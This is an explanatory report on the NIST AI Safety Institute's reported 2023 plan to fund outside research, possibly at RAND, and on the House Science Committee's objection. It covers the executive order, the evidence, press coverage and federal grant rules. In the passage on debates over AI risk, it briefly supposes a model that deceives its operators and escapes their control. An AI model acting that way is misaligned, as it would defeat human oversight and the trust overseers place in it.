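# NIST's planned AI safety research awards of 2023, RAND, and the House Science Committee's complaint

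## The institutions and terms in the dispute

In December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. They objected that NIST's new AI Safety Institute planned to pay outside groups for research without public notice or competition. Politico's article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited anonymous sources who said one intended recipient was RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million that year from the funder Open Philanthropy. A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was exploring options for a competitive process and had made no decisions. No public record of such an award to RAND has been found.

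### NIST and its voluntary guidance

Congress founded NIST in 1901, when American industry had what NIST (2009) calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" and faced better-equipped rivals in Britain and Germany. The agency's core work is still measurement science, the study of how to measure things validly and repeatably. Products from atomic clocks to computer chips rely on its measurements and standards.

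NIST does not regulate AI. It cannot fine a developer or take a model off the market, and firms follow its guidance either by choice or because a customer, a regulator or Congress requires them to. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, its main AI guidance that year. Congress had required the framework, and the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) traces that requirement to a bipartisan law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from the law firm Husch Blackwell, notes that adoption is voluntary and that NIST designed the framework for every industry.

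The framework is a method for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, but it does not supply the measurements. A laboratory can check its scale against a reference weight, but no comparable standard exists for the safety of a chatbot. NIST wrote in its notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) that organisations could not put the framework to use without better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems. It said the field needed "a new measurement science", which the AI Safety Institute was to help build.

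### Executive Order 14110 and the founding of the institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covers most of the federal government, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). NIST's main tasks were these:

- Within 270 days, write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI and another to its existing guide to secure software development; start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity; write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws; and help to provide test environments.
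- Within 180 days, begin work with industry on how sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA should screen their orders, so that nobody can buy the makings of a pathogen.
- Within 365 days, write guidelines by which agencies can judge differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what shared data reveal about any one person.
- Within 90 days of new White House guidance on the government's own use of AI, produce tools to help agencies follow it.

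NIST also counts among its tasks some work that the president assigned to the Secretary of Commerce, including standards for labelling AI-generated content and a plan for international engagement on AI standards. Most of the work was due within 270 days, by late July 2024.

Several clauses gave NIST's guidance more force than the word "voluntary" suggests, though none of this made NIST a regulator. Commerce was to require developers of the most powerful models to report those models' results in red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines. The Department of Homeland Security had to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, where appropriate, into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and White House officials then had to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. It therefore matters who does the research behind a NIST benchmark, because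 that research could affect what a power company or an AI developer had to do.

The words "AI Safety Institute" do not appear in the order, but the December letter says the order created the institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, who signed the letter, repeats the claim. The mistake is understandable because the president used the order to create other bodies with similar names, including a White House AI Council and an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board at Homeland Security.

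The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November, two days after the order, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce's own release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said that the department would set up the institute through NIST to support the duties the order had given to Commerce. Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency* likewise says that the president issued the order and then, as a separate step, directed Commerce to create the institute. The committee leaders were therefore wrong about the institute's legal origin, though they described its purpose correctly.

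The order contains no instructions on how the institute should spend money. Elsewhere it is quite specific about outside research, requiring the Secretary of Defense, for example, to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity. It does not require NIST to hire a particular body, and it gave NIST no new funds. If NIST did mean to pay RAND, the order neither required it to choose RAND nor exempted it from the ordinary rules for federal awards.

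The institute's announced work was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for new risks. Commerce said from the start that the institute would draw on outside expertise from universities, companies, other parts of government and civil society. In December 2023 the institute did not yet have a named director or chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records that Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer on 7 February 2024. The committee leaders addressed their letter to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST as a whole.

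President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and in a further order told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The institute survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Keeping it would have been harder if the order had been its charter. It has since changed names again, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

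### Terms for research with outside partners

Extramural research is research that an agency pays an outside organisation to do. A grant is money that an agency gives to an outside body for a public purpose, whereas under a contract the agency buys something for its own use. In a notice of funding opportunity, an agency publicly invites applications for a federal grant and explains how it will judge them. In merit review, reviewers, usually independent experts, judge applications against published criteria. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory works with an outside partner but pays it no money.

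NIST was already using CRADAs for the institute when the committee leaders wrote. On 2 November 2023 NIST published a call for members of an AI Safety Institute Consortium, open to any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants sent a letter of interest describing their intended role, expertise and contributions. NIST accepted complete letters on a first come, first served basis, and in most cases new members then had to sign a CRADA. Husch Blackwell put the membership at over 200 when Raimondo announced it in February 2024.

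The consortium was public and open, but it did not select members through a contest on scientific merit, and it paid them nothing. The planned awards differed in two ways that mattered to the committee. They involved money, and by the committee's account, NIST had issued no public call for them.

### RAND, Open Philanthropy and the argument over AI risk

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation based in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a project for the US Army Air Forces at the end of the Second World War, and it still works largely for the US government, mainly on defence but also on health, education and technology. It runs several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research bodies that an outside organisation operates for a sponsoring agency. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, testified before the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023 (*Advancing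 Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), less than six months before the committee's leaders wrote to NIST.

Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It pays for work on global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research, and is one of the largest private funders of research on the risks of advanced AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

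Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It took shape around 2010, and many of its early members gave to charities that fight malaria and extreme poverty. Many later turned to dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Its defenders value its willingness to compare causes and act on the results. Its critics complain that a few rich donors set its priorities and that speculative future harms crowd out present ones. Open Philanthropy has long had close ties to the movement, and Politico's reporter described RAND as also tied to it.

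AI researchers also disagree about the complaint's subject of future and present harms. Some stress possible catastrophes, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or one that deceives its operators and escapes their control. Others stress harms that people already suffer, such as when an automated system wrongly rejects a tenant or job applicant. The Federal Register text of the order covers both concerns. It defines the riskiest models partly by their potential to help with weapons, enable cyberattacks or evade human control, and it has a separate part on discrimination in hiring, housing and criminal justice.

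Many people worry about both kinds of harm, and both camps want better tests. But testing whether AI helps with bioweapons requires different experts than testing for biased hiring, so an agency's choice of outside researchers partly determines which harms it learns to measure first. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, is on the side that stresses present harms. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the December letter, called existing AI safety methods contested, and urged NIST to build methods that are sound and protect people's rights.

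### The House Science Committee

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology drafts the laws that set NIST's tasks and oversees how the agency carries them out. It can hold hearings, ask for documents and briefings, and issue subpoenas. The appropriations committees set NIST's yearly budget, and the Science Committee has no vote on individual grants. A letter from its leaders is not binding, but an agency has strong reasons to answer one because the same people will help write the next law on its powers.

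Republicans held the House in 2023, so each chair was a Republican and each ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, was a Democrat. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee lists six signatories of the complaint. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren were chair and ranking member of the full committee, Mike Collins and Haley Stevens of the research and technology subcommittee, and Jay Obernolte and Foushee of the investigations and oversight subcommittee.

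The signatories were familiar with NIST's work on AI and not opposed to it. On 18 October 2023, eight weeks before the letter, Tabassi, then the head of NIST's programme on trustworthy AI, had appeared before the two subcommittees; her statement is Tabassi (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. Lucas had publicly congratulated the agency on its framework in January. The signatories began by applauding NIST's efforts, in a passage that appears in Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), and recalled the committee's support for that work in two earlier laws. They asked for a briefing on how the institute would work and use its funds.

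## What the letter, the briefings and the press reports establish

The complaint began with a briefing on 2 November 2023, the day after the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute. By the committee's account, NIST staff told committee staff that the institute planned to fund research by two outside groups. NIST published an open call for consortium members the same day, but it covered only unpaid work.

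NIST staff did not mention the planned awards at NIST's public listening session on 17 November or at its briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The committee leaders sent their letter on 14 December, six weeks after their staff had first heard of the awards.

NIST staff may have kept quiet because they did not want rival applicants to come forward, because they thought the plan too unsettled to announce, or because they had already begun to rethink it. The dates fit all three explanations, but they show why the committee leaders complained about transparency in particular. Their staff had learned in a private meeting about money that other researchers did not know they could compete for.

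### What the signatories asked for

Lucas and Lofgren led the letter, and the four subcommittee leaders joined them. The six asked for a briefing and pressed the agency to award research money transparently and hold recipients to the same standards as other federally funded science, according to a release Rep. Valerie Foushee's office issued the next day.

The signatories wanted NIST to take its time but did not ask it to stop. In one sentence quoted in the release, which begins "As NIST prepares to fund extramural research on AI safety", they assumed that the funding would go ahead. They wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right", and that developing new sets of tests, with suitable metrics, for successive generations of language models could take years. That estimate excluded the further work of studying how different industries use the models. The executive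 order's main deadline for NIST was little more than seven months away.

On 22 February 2024, ten weeks after the letter, half of its signatories asked the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish the institute. Stevens and Obernolte led the request, and Lofgren joined them (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). A bipartisan group of senators had asked Senate appropriators for the same sum in January. The House request makes it hard to read the December complaint as an attack on the institute itself, though it doesn't show whether NIST had answered the complaint.

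### How well the evidence supports each claim

Later accounts often run together things that the committee said openly and things that Politico learned from people it did not name. The main claims rest on quite different support:

| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The institute planned to pay for outside research | The six signatories | On the record, and consistent with NIST's reply |
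| The plan was to fund two outside groups | A spokesperson for Lucas | On the record, but only from the committee's side |
| NIST had announced no competition for the money | The signatories | On the record, and consistent with NIST's reply |
| RAND was one of the two groups | Two anonymous sources, to Politico | Reported, without public confirmation from NIST |
| The name of the other group | Nobody | Unknown |
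| NIST had made a final decision on the awards | Nobody on the record | NIST denied it |

The statement from Lucas's spokesperson is good evidence that NIST planned two awards. The spokesperson spoke openly for the chair of the committee that oversees NIST, and NIST could have contradicted a false account. But it is one side's account of a closed meeting. NIST staff might have described two likely partners as an example of what the institute could do, and committee staff might have thought the choice was final. A written agenda or slides from 2 November would help settle this.

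NIST replied publicly, through Politico, that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This supports part of the complaint, because it implies that NIST had not yet announced a competition. It also contradicts the strongest version of the complaint, that NIST had already committed money to RAND.

The reply does not establish what NIST intended on 2 November. The agency may never have settled on two recipients, or it may have planned to pay them directly and changed its plan after the committee objected. In the second case, "no determinations have been made" would still have been true in December if no official had signed an award. An agency can plan an award down to the recipient and topic without having made a formal decision, so the committee and NIST could both have been telling the truth.

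The evidence that RAND was involved is weaker. It comes from two unnamed sources, and readers can't tell whether they knew of the plan independently or had both heard it from the same person. Readers also can't tell whether either source had a stake in the outcome, such as hoping to compete for the money or disliking RAND's work on AI. Still, Politico's reporter knew who the sources were and could judge them, and the claim fits the on-the-record statement that there were two groups. It is reasonable to think that RAND was probably under consideration, and to keep calling the award "reported".

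Nobody has publicly identified the other group, and its identity matters more than the coverage suggests. Much of the interest in the story came from RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. If the other group had similar ties, that would suggest NIST was drawing on one narrow circle of researchers. If it was, say, a university laboratory without them, NIST may simply have been turning to organisations that already had relevant work under way. Until the group is identified, the argument about a pattern rests on a single reported case.

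DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) acknowledged that the letter did not mention RAND by name. But the signatories cited a RAND report on AI and biological attacks when they criticised the quality of AI safety research, and from this the article concluded that the committee was worried about RAND's influence.

The citation of a RAND report is some evidence that NIST planned to pay RAND, but it doesn't establish it. If the signatories knew that RAND was a likely recipient, they had an obvious reason to choose a RAND report as their example. But they also had a reason to choose it if they didn't know, since it dealt with one of the most widely discussed dangers of AI and came from a well-known institution. The footnote shows only that they doubted a piece of RAND's research. DailyAI also hedged about the award, writing of what would follow "if" RAND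 was one of the two organisations.

### How the press told the story

Politico's story focused on influence, presenting the planned award as a partnership between a federal agency and a think tank with ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. WIRED used the same letter for a story about money, reporting that the agency's budget was so small that it might have to rely on private companies for expertise it lacked.

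Several parts of the letter fit Politico's account. The signatories expressed concern about how the institute would fund outside organisations and about "the transparency of those awards". They called findings in the AI safety community "often self-referential", which is close to the charge that a small circle of like-minded people cite and fund each other. They also cited the RAND report. But in the passages that Foushee's office and the press quoted, they did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or any billionaire. Politico added that part of the story from its own reporting.

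The support for WIRED's reading is less direct. The signatories warned against rushing and estimated that good tests could take years, which suggests that NIST had more work than it could do well in the time allowed. That would give it a strong motive to hire someone who had already started. The signatories also complained of organisations that "hide behind secrecy", which could apply to AI companies that publish claims about their models without the data behind them. But they did not single out companies, and the quoted passages contain nothing about NIST's budget. WIRED explained why NIST might have wanted outside help, while the signatories objected to how it planned to get that help.

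These two stories are compatible. A shortage of money and staff could push NIST towards outside groups, and the groups best placed to help at short notice could be those that a few wealthy donors had already funded. But Politico's story suggests a need for rules on funders and conflicts of interest, while WIRED's suggests that Congress should give NIST a larger budget. Either story can distract from the signatories' own request for openness and sound science.

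Nextgov's article stayed closer to the committee leaders' letter. It covered the letter as a matter of grant transparency and research quality and never mentioned RAND. The reporter thought the main worry was that a recipient might not follow good scientific practice, and emphasized oversight of the research the grants would produce. That is a fair reading of much of the letter, though it gives less weight to how NIST would choose the recipients.

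In February 2024, VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* credited Politico for its account of the letter, but stated that the lawmakers had said they were particularly concerned about a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. They had not said so in the letter, which named no recipient. VentureBeat had presented a claim from Politico's two anonymous sources as a public statement by six members of Congress. Anyone who relied on its article would think the evidence about RAND was much stronger than it was.

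### Whether NIST ever paid RAND

Three web searches for NIST awards to RAND returned awards from the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, but none from NIST. The searches did not include a direct query of USAspending, the government's database of federal awards, so they could have missed a NIST award.

They do carry some weight, because awards of moderate size to RAND are easy to find. HigherGov's *Cooperative Agreement HQ00342420010*, for example, lists a $10 million Defense Department award of August 2024. Under it, RAND compares the scientific and technological strength of the United States with that of its main competitors over three years. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work.

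In 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre to test and evaluate modern AI systems. Both announced the award, and the university named the programme behind it as NIST's Measurement Science and Engineering Research Grant Program. HigherGov's *Project Grant 60NANB24D231* lists the same programme and gives a two-year term from 1 October 2024. There is no known link between this grant and the two awards that NIST staff had described in November 2023. The grant does show the public record that a NIST award in this field normally leaves: an announcement from the agency, another from the recipient and an entry in the spending data. After the publicity of December 2023, a similar award to RAND would have been hard to miss.

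A search for direct awards from NIST to RAND could still miss an indirect payment. RAND runs research centres for other federal agencies, and NIST could have transferred money to one of those agencies to pay for work under an existing contract, in which case the other agency might be listed as making the award. RAND could also have received a share of a grant that NIST gave to someone else. There is no evidence that either happened.

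RAND's federal audits are another place to look for a NIST award. Organisations that spend large sums of federal money must have an independent auditor examine that spending every year. ProcurementExpress' *The Rand Corporation* puts RAND's audited federal spending at about $300 million for 2023, $315 million for 2024 and $323 million for 2025. An award of a few million dollars would not be noticeable in those totals, but the full audits include a schedule that breaks the spending down by agency and programme, so a reader could check for one without relying on a search engine.

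Laurie Locascio appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 May 2024, and members then sent her written questions. NIST's written answers show that Lucas, who had led the December letter with Lofgren, asked seven questions, including why the institute needed $50 million and why it had taken until 21 May to publish a document setting out its vision. He did not ask about the planned awards or RAND. Lofgren's opening questions were about a database of software flaws, cybersecurity, plastics recycling and forensic science.

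The lawmakers may have had their answer by then, since the letter had asked for a briefing and congressional staff usually receive such briefings in private. VentureBeat's article, published eight weeks after the letter, mentioned the complaint but reported neither a written reply nor a briefing. It also noted that NIST had disclosed little about how the institute would work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the outlet she knew nothing about the institute's plans for research grants. She is only one person, but she worked in the field that such grants would fund.

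In its answer about the $50 million, NIST proposed to spend $40.1 million on the institute and $9.9 million on related work in its laboratories. It described a programme to test the most advanced models before their release, voluntary guidelines for governing them, and new methods to test their capabilities, risks and safeguards. It also promised to engage with industry, universities and civil society. NIST did not mention grants to outside groups, which the committee leaders had understood six months earlier to be part of the institute's work. It may have dropped the idea, or simply left it out of a short answer about the budget.

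If NIST did drop the planned awards, the letter may not have been the only cause, because the agency was cutting existing grants and had little money for new ones. Lofgren said the 2024 budget cut NIST's programmes by 10 per cent. NIST told her that it had limited its grants to American universities and scaled back other work to keep the database of software flaws going. She also noted that the agency had ended its funding for a forensic science centre led by Iowa State University.

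NIST probably never made the reported award to RAND. In December 2023 the agency said it had made no decisions and was considering a competition. Its budget then shrank, and no evidence of a payment has surfaced since. The case is circumstantial, but searching USAspending by both awarding and funding agency, and checking the agency schedules in RAND's audits from 2023 onwards, would come close to settling it.

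## Public notice and competition in federal research awards

Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, described the complaint in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. It conflated three duties that federal rules treat separately: announcing funding before awarding it, letting other organisations compete for it, and telling Congress about it.

An agency can meet one of these duties and neglect the others. It might publish a notice so narrow that only one organisation could win, or brief Congress on an award that nobody else could apply for. In November 2023 NIST told committee staff about its plan sooner than the rules required. The kind of award it meant to make determined whether it also had to tell other researchers.

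### Contracts, grants and other instruments

The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 requires agencies to choose a legal instrument according to what the money is for. The Department of Commerce's *Grants and Cooperative Agreements Manual* (2021) applies the act to NIST and the department's other bureaus. The 2021 edition was probably still in force in late 2023, since the next known edition is from 2024.

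A federal agency needs a contract to buy something for the government's own use, and a grant or a cooperative agreement to support a public purpose. With a grant, the agency expects to stay largely out of the work, but under a cooperative agreement its scientists might work with the recipient's, or it might keep the power to halt the project.

If NIST wanted RAND to write tests for NIST's staff to run, it would need a contract. If it wanted RAND to develop testing methods that anyone could use, a grant would fit. If NIST scientists were to develop those methods with RAND, a cooperative agreement would fit.

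The type of award determines which rules apply. Contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Grants and cooperative agreements fall under part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200) and, at Commerce, also under the department's manual. Agencies can generally contract for what they need without special permission, but they may make a grant only where a statute authorises it. NIST has that authority for research in its field.

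A CRADA would have been no use for a paid study.

An FFRDC works under a long-term contract with its sponsoring agency, which can assign it new tasks without holding a competition for each. NIST sponsors one, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the nonprofit MITRE has run since 2014. MITRE (2024) announced that NIST had renewed the contract until 2029. RAND's FFRDCs have other sponsors, mostly in defence and homeland security, so NIST would have to go through one of those agencies to use them.

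### The rules in late 2023

Before its revision in October 2024, 2 CFR 200.204 required agencies to give public notice of discretionary grants and cooperative agreements "that are competed", according to the text on CustomsMobile (2024), a site that republishes federal rules. An award is discretionary when the agency chooses the recipient, rather than Congress reserving the award by law for a particular body. This rule did not require agencies to hold a competition.

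The notice had to describe the programme, the deadlines, who could apply and how the agency would judge applications. Agencies generally had to allow at least 60 days for applications. They could choose a shorter period, but could go below 30 days only if the agency's head or a delegate found exigent circumstances. The White House Office of Management and Budget had set these limits in the same words by the time of OMB (2014). Under the slightly looser current version, in CustomsMobile (2026), an agency "should" allow 60 days and may decide that less is enough, but it still needs exigent circumstances to go below 30.

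Direct awards were still subject to some scrutiny. 2 CFR 200.205 required agencies to conduct a merit review of discretionary awards, using written standards, unless a statute prohibited it. Commerce's manual called for at least three qualified reviewers for a new award, competitive or not. The reviewers could be NIST employees, and their advice did not bind the official who recommended the funding. NIST also had to assign each award to a programme in the government's public catalogue of federal assistance and publish the award on a government website after making it. Other researchers would therefore normally learn of a direct grant, but too late to apply.

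The duty to compete came mainly from the manual. Commerce's policy was to award discretionary money only after "maximum practicable competition", and to approve noncompetitive applications only in "unusual and extraordinary circumstances". Leaving aside later awards to long-term partners that had originally won a competition, a program officer who wanted an exception had to justify it in writing on at least one of five grounds:

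- Only one suitable applicant exists, for example because it holds proprietary information, has invested substantially in the work, has a unique approach or is the only organisation known to be capable.
- The work is so unusually and compellingly urgent that a full competition would seriously compromise the public interest.
- A treaty or international agreement rules out competition.
- The Secretary of Commerce determines in writing that disclosing the support would compromise national security.
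- The head of the bureau, or a delegate, determines in writing that a competition would not be in the public interest in that case.

The program officer's memorandum then went to a grants officer, the only official who could commit the money. The grants officer had to decide independently whether the justification was good enough. The department's lawyers normally reviewed every noncompetitive award, but competitive ones only above $250,000. The manual also treated frequent exceptions as a sign of a badly written notice. If more than 5 per cent of a programme's awards in a year began with the recipients' own proposals, the program officer was supposed to re-examine the notice and correct it if necessary.

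The grants office sent information about an award to Commerce's legislative affairs office for a congressional notification only once the award was ready for approval, so this step did not cover awards that staff were still planning. NIST therefore does not appear to have broken a notification rule by leaving its plans out of the December briefing, although the omission was bound to annoy the committee that oversees it.

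### How NIST could have funded RAND

Suppose that on 3 November 2023 NIST officials wanted to pay RAND for a year-long study of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. (This example is invented, because nobody has disclosed the subject of the planned awards.) NIST could lawfully have funded the study in several ways.

NIST could have held an open competition. If it had published a notice on 3 November 2023, a 30-day application period would have ended on 3 December and a 60-day period on 2 January 2024. Reviewers would then have scored the applications and NIST would have ranked them, and RAND might have lost. A NIST official could have chosen RAND over a higher-scoring applicant only for reasons that the notice allowed, with a written explanation in the file.

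NIST regularly invites applications for research in measurement science through a standing notice. The May 2025 edition, which appears in Grantable's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs*, covers AI among many other subjects, and NIST considers applications as they arrive. If a similar edition was open in November 2023, RAND could also have applied under it, without a new announcement.

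Such a notice would also have made a direct grant harder to justify. Under the manual, NIST could not fund an unsolicited application outside the competitive process if the application fell within the scope of a competition it had already announced. NIST had to return the application or hold it for the next round. To give RAND a direct grant, NIST would have had to explain why a study of AI testing fell outside a notice for research on measurement and AI.

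If NIST got past that obstacle, it would have needed one of the five grounds. It would have had trouble showing that only RAND could do the work. Under the manual, an applicant's own claim to hold unique information was not enough, and an officer who thought only one organisation was capable had to explain how they had reached that conclusion, for instance by contacting other possible recipients. Perhaps very few of the organisations that later joined NIST's consortium could have run a study of biological attacks, but NIST would have had to check whether others could.

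NIST might have argued instead that RAND had already invested heavily in the subject. Under the manual, this counted only if the applicant had used its own resources, which excluded earlier federal awards. The manual did not specify whether private donations qualified as an applicant's own resources. If they did, a philanthropist could help an organisation qualify for a direct federal grant by paying for its early work. RAND's money from Open Philanthropy would then be relevant in a way that the press did not discuss.

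The executive order's deadlines would have supported a claim of urgency, but the regulations already allowed a shorter application period for urgent cases, so NIST would have had to explain why even 30 days was too long. The national security ground applied only when disclosing the support itself would do damage, which is hard to claim for every study of a dangerous subject.

The public interest would probably have been the easiest ground for skipping a competition. NIST's director could have determined in writing, with a rational basis, that a competition was not in the public interest. The manual gave a pilot project as an example of what might qualify, and officials could plausibly have described the new institute's first outside study as a pilot. A cooperative agreement with RAND would have needed the same justification as a grant.

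A contract would have been subject to the FAR, which requires full and open competition by default and has its own list of exceptions, similar to Commerce's. Before awarding a sole-source contract of any size, the agency normally has to publish a notice and consider responses from other organisations that think they can do the work. It must write a justification and, in most cases, publish it soon after the award. If it relies on the public interest exception, it must also notify Congress at least 30 days in advance. A direct contract would have given RAND's rivals more warning than a direct grant.

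NIST could also have funded work at RAND through another agency. The Economy Act allows one federal agency to order and pay for work from another, so NIST could have asked the sponsor of a RAND FFRDC to assign the study. NIST would have had to show in writing that the order met the act's conditions, including that a commercial supplier could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. The sponsor would have had to agree, and the study would have had to fit the centre's mission. None of these steps required a public call for competing proposals. But NIST could not have used a transfer to avoid the grant rules. If the other agency awarded the money as a grant, both agencies needed grant-making authority and the usual procedures for awarding grants applied.

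| Route to RAND | Public notice before the award | Competition | Written justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive grant or cooperative agreement | Yes, generally for 60 days | Yes | Scores, ranking and reasons for the selection |
| Application under a standing notice | Yes, but not of this particular project | On published criteria, perhaps without close rivals | Reviewers' evaluations and basis for the selection |
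| Direct grant or cooperative agreement | No | No | Memorandum on one of the five grounds |
| Competitive contract | Yes | Yes | Record of how the agency chose the winner |
| Sole-source contract | Usually | No, but others can respond to the notice | Justification, which the agency normally publishes |
| Order through a RAND FFRDC | No | No new competition | Showing that the order meets the Economy Act's conditions |
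| CRADA | No general requirement | No general requirement | None for payment, since NIST cannot pay the partner |

Commerce can also enter joint projects with nonprofit and research organisations on matters of mutual interest, if the arrangement is equitable. The manual's short entry on these agreements requires clearance from the department's lawyers and does not mention competition. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation, so it might have qualified.

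### What the letter could prove

The committee leaders could show that NIST had described two intended recipients before it published any call for applications. This did not prove that NIST had broken the law, because the awards were still only planned and had not been announced. NIST could still have written a justification for direct grants, opened a competition or dropped the plan. In its reply to Politico, NIST suggested that it would hold a competition.

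The timing makes it unlikely that NIST had finished the process for a direct grant. Its staff described the awards one day after Commerce announced the institute. By then NIST would have needed applications, reviews by three people, a memorandum, a legal review and the grants officer's approval. NIST may have begun before the announcement, but it seems more likely that staff were describing what they hoped to do.

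Evidence of a breach would have to come from inside the award process. The committee could have asked for the memorandum and looked for missing or weak reasons. It could also have asked whether anyone at NIST had promised RAND the money, since the manual barred other officials from telling applicants of an award, even informally, before the grants officer had notified them. Nobody has publicly alleged such a promise.

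The letter was stronger as a complaint about policy. Commerce had committed to normally using competition, so NIST owed the committee an explanation if it meant to do something else. The leaders also asked at a sensible time, because an agency can easily change its plan before making an award, but afterwards it may have to cancel a project for which the recipient has already hired staff.

### Arguments over direct awards

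One argument for a direct award is that few groups can do some of this work. A study of AI and biological attacks needs people who understand both subjects and can handle dangerous information. If only two or three such teams exist and agency staff know them all, a competition may delay the award by months, and the agency may learn very little from it.

Competitions also take up the time of applicants who don't win. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Comment RE*, a 2026 submission on federal grant rules, describes a competitive application as months of work for researchers and administrators. If an agency has already chosen a recipient, inviting others to compete wastes their time.

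Agency staff may be wrong about who is qualified. They know the groups they have worked with or whose reports they have read, but a new field has many people they have never met. An open call is one way to find them. The manual's reviewers don't solve this problem, because in a direct award they see only one application. They can judge whether RAND's proposal is sound, but not whether someone else would have made a better one.

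Urgency is a stronger reason to make awards quickly than to make them in secret. NIST had less than nine months to meet the order's main deadlines, and a later section considers whether that left time for a competition. An agency in a hurry can shorten the application period, ask for brief proposals, or make a small first award while it prepares a competition for the rest. A direct award of a few hundred thousand dollars for a six-month pilot would be much easier to defend than one of several million for three years. The size of NIST's planned awards is unknown.

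Some of the work might also be too sensitive to describe in public. A detailed notice could reveal the weaknesses that testers expect to find, or the kinds of pathogen that worry them most. An agency can usually avoid this by announcing the general subject and giving the details only to vetted applicants. That takes effort and would not work for every project, but it would have worked for most of what the new institute had announced.

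Critics of direct awards have a strong point that these awards leave a weaker record than ranked competitions. In a ranked competition, the manual required NIST to keep the reviewers' scores, the ranking, a list of rejected applications and the reasons for the choice, so an investigator could later check whether officials had passed over a better proposal. A direct award leaves a memorandum justifying the choice of one recipient, and because there are no losing applicants, nobody has an obvious reason to ask for it. The Government Accountability Office hears protests from companies that lose federal contracts, but it generally does not hear such protests about grants. The manual was also an internal document, so an outside researcher would have struggled to enforce it.

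The public has other checks on these awards. The agency must publish the award, journalists and rivals can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and Congress can demand the file. These checks sometimes work, but they are slow and depend on somebody noticing.

Well-connected organisations may have an advantage in competitions too. An organisation with friends in an agency may know what its staff want to fund, and a large institution can afford full-time application writers. Under the manual, NIST could choose a lower-ranked applicant if its published priorities supported the choice. Competition lets outsiders apply and makes officials explain their decisions, which reduces the advantage of connections but does not remove it.

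Based on what is publicly known, NIST had a weak case for funding RAND without a competition but a reasonable one for moving quickly. It could have followed a practice from federal contracting by publishing its intention to fund RAND and giving other groups two or three weeks to show they could do the same work. NIST would have had good evidence for a direct award if no credible group had responded, and would have known it needed a competition if several had.

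### The Carnegie Mellon and MITRE awards

NIST's later AI awards give some idea of what process it considers adequate. Its $6 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2024 is the closest comparison to the planned 2023 awards, because it pays an outside organisation for research on testing AI. According to HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, the work includes a taxonomy of threats against large language models, a set of attacks for testing new models and better measures of how well a model withstands attack.

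NIST made the grant through its general Measurement Science and Engineering programme, whose standing notice RAND might also have used. The May 2025 edition of that notice, published after the award, runs to 71 pages and covers 13 grant programmes, on subjects including fire research, neutron science and semiconductors. Nearly any organisation outside the federal government can apply, and NIST expected to make about 300 awards. Carnegie Mellon applied under an earlier edition, which may have differed in detail.

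The grant does well by the letter's standard for public notice. A researcher at another university could have learned that NIST funded work on AI, read the criteria and applied.

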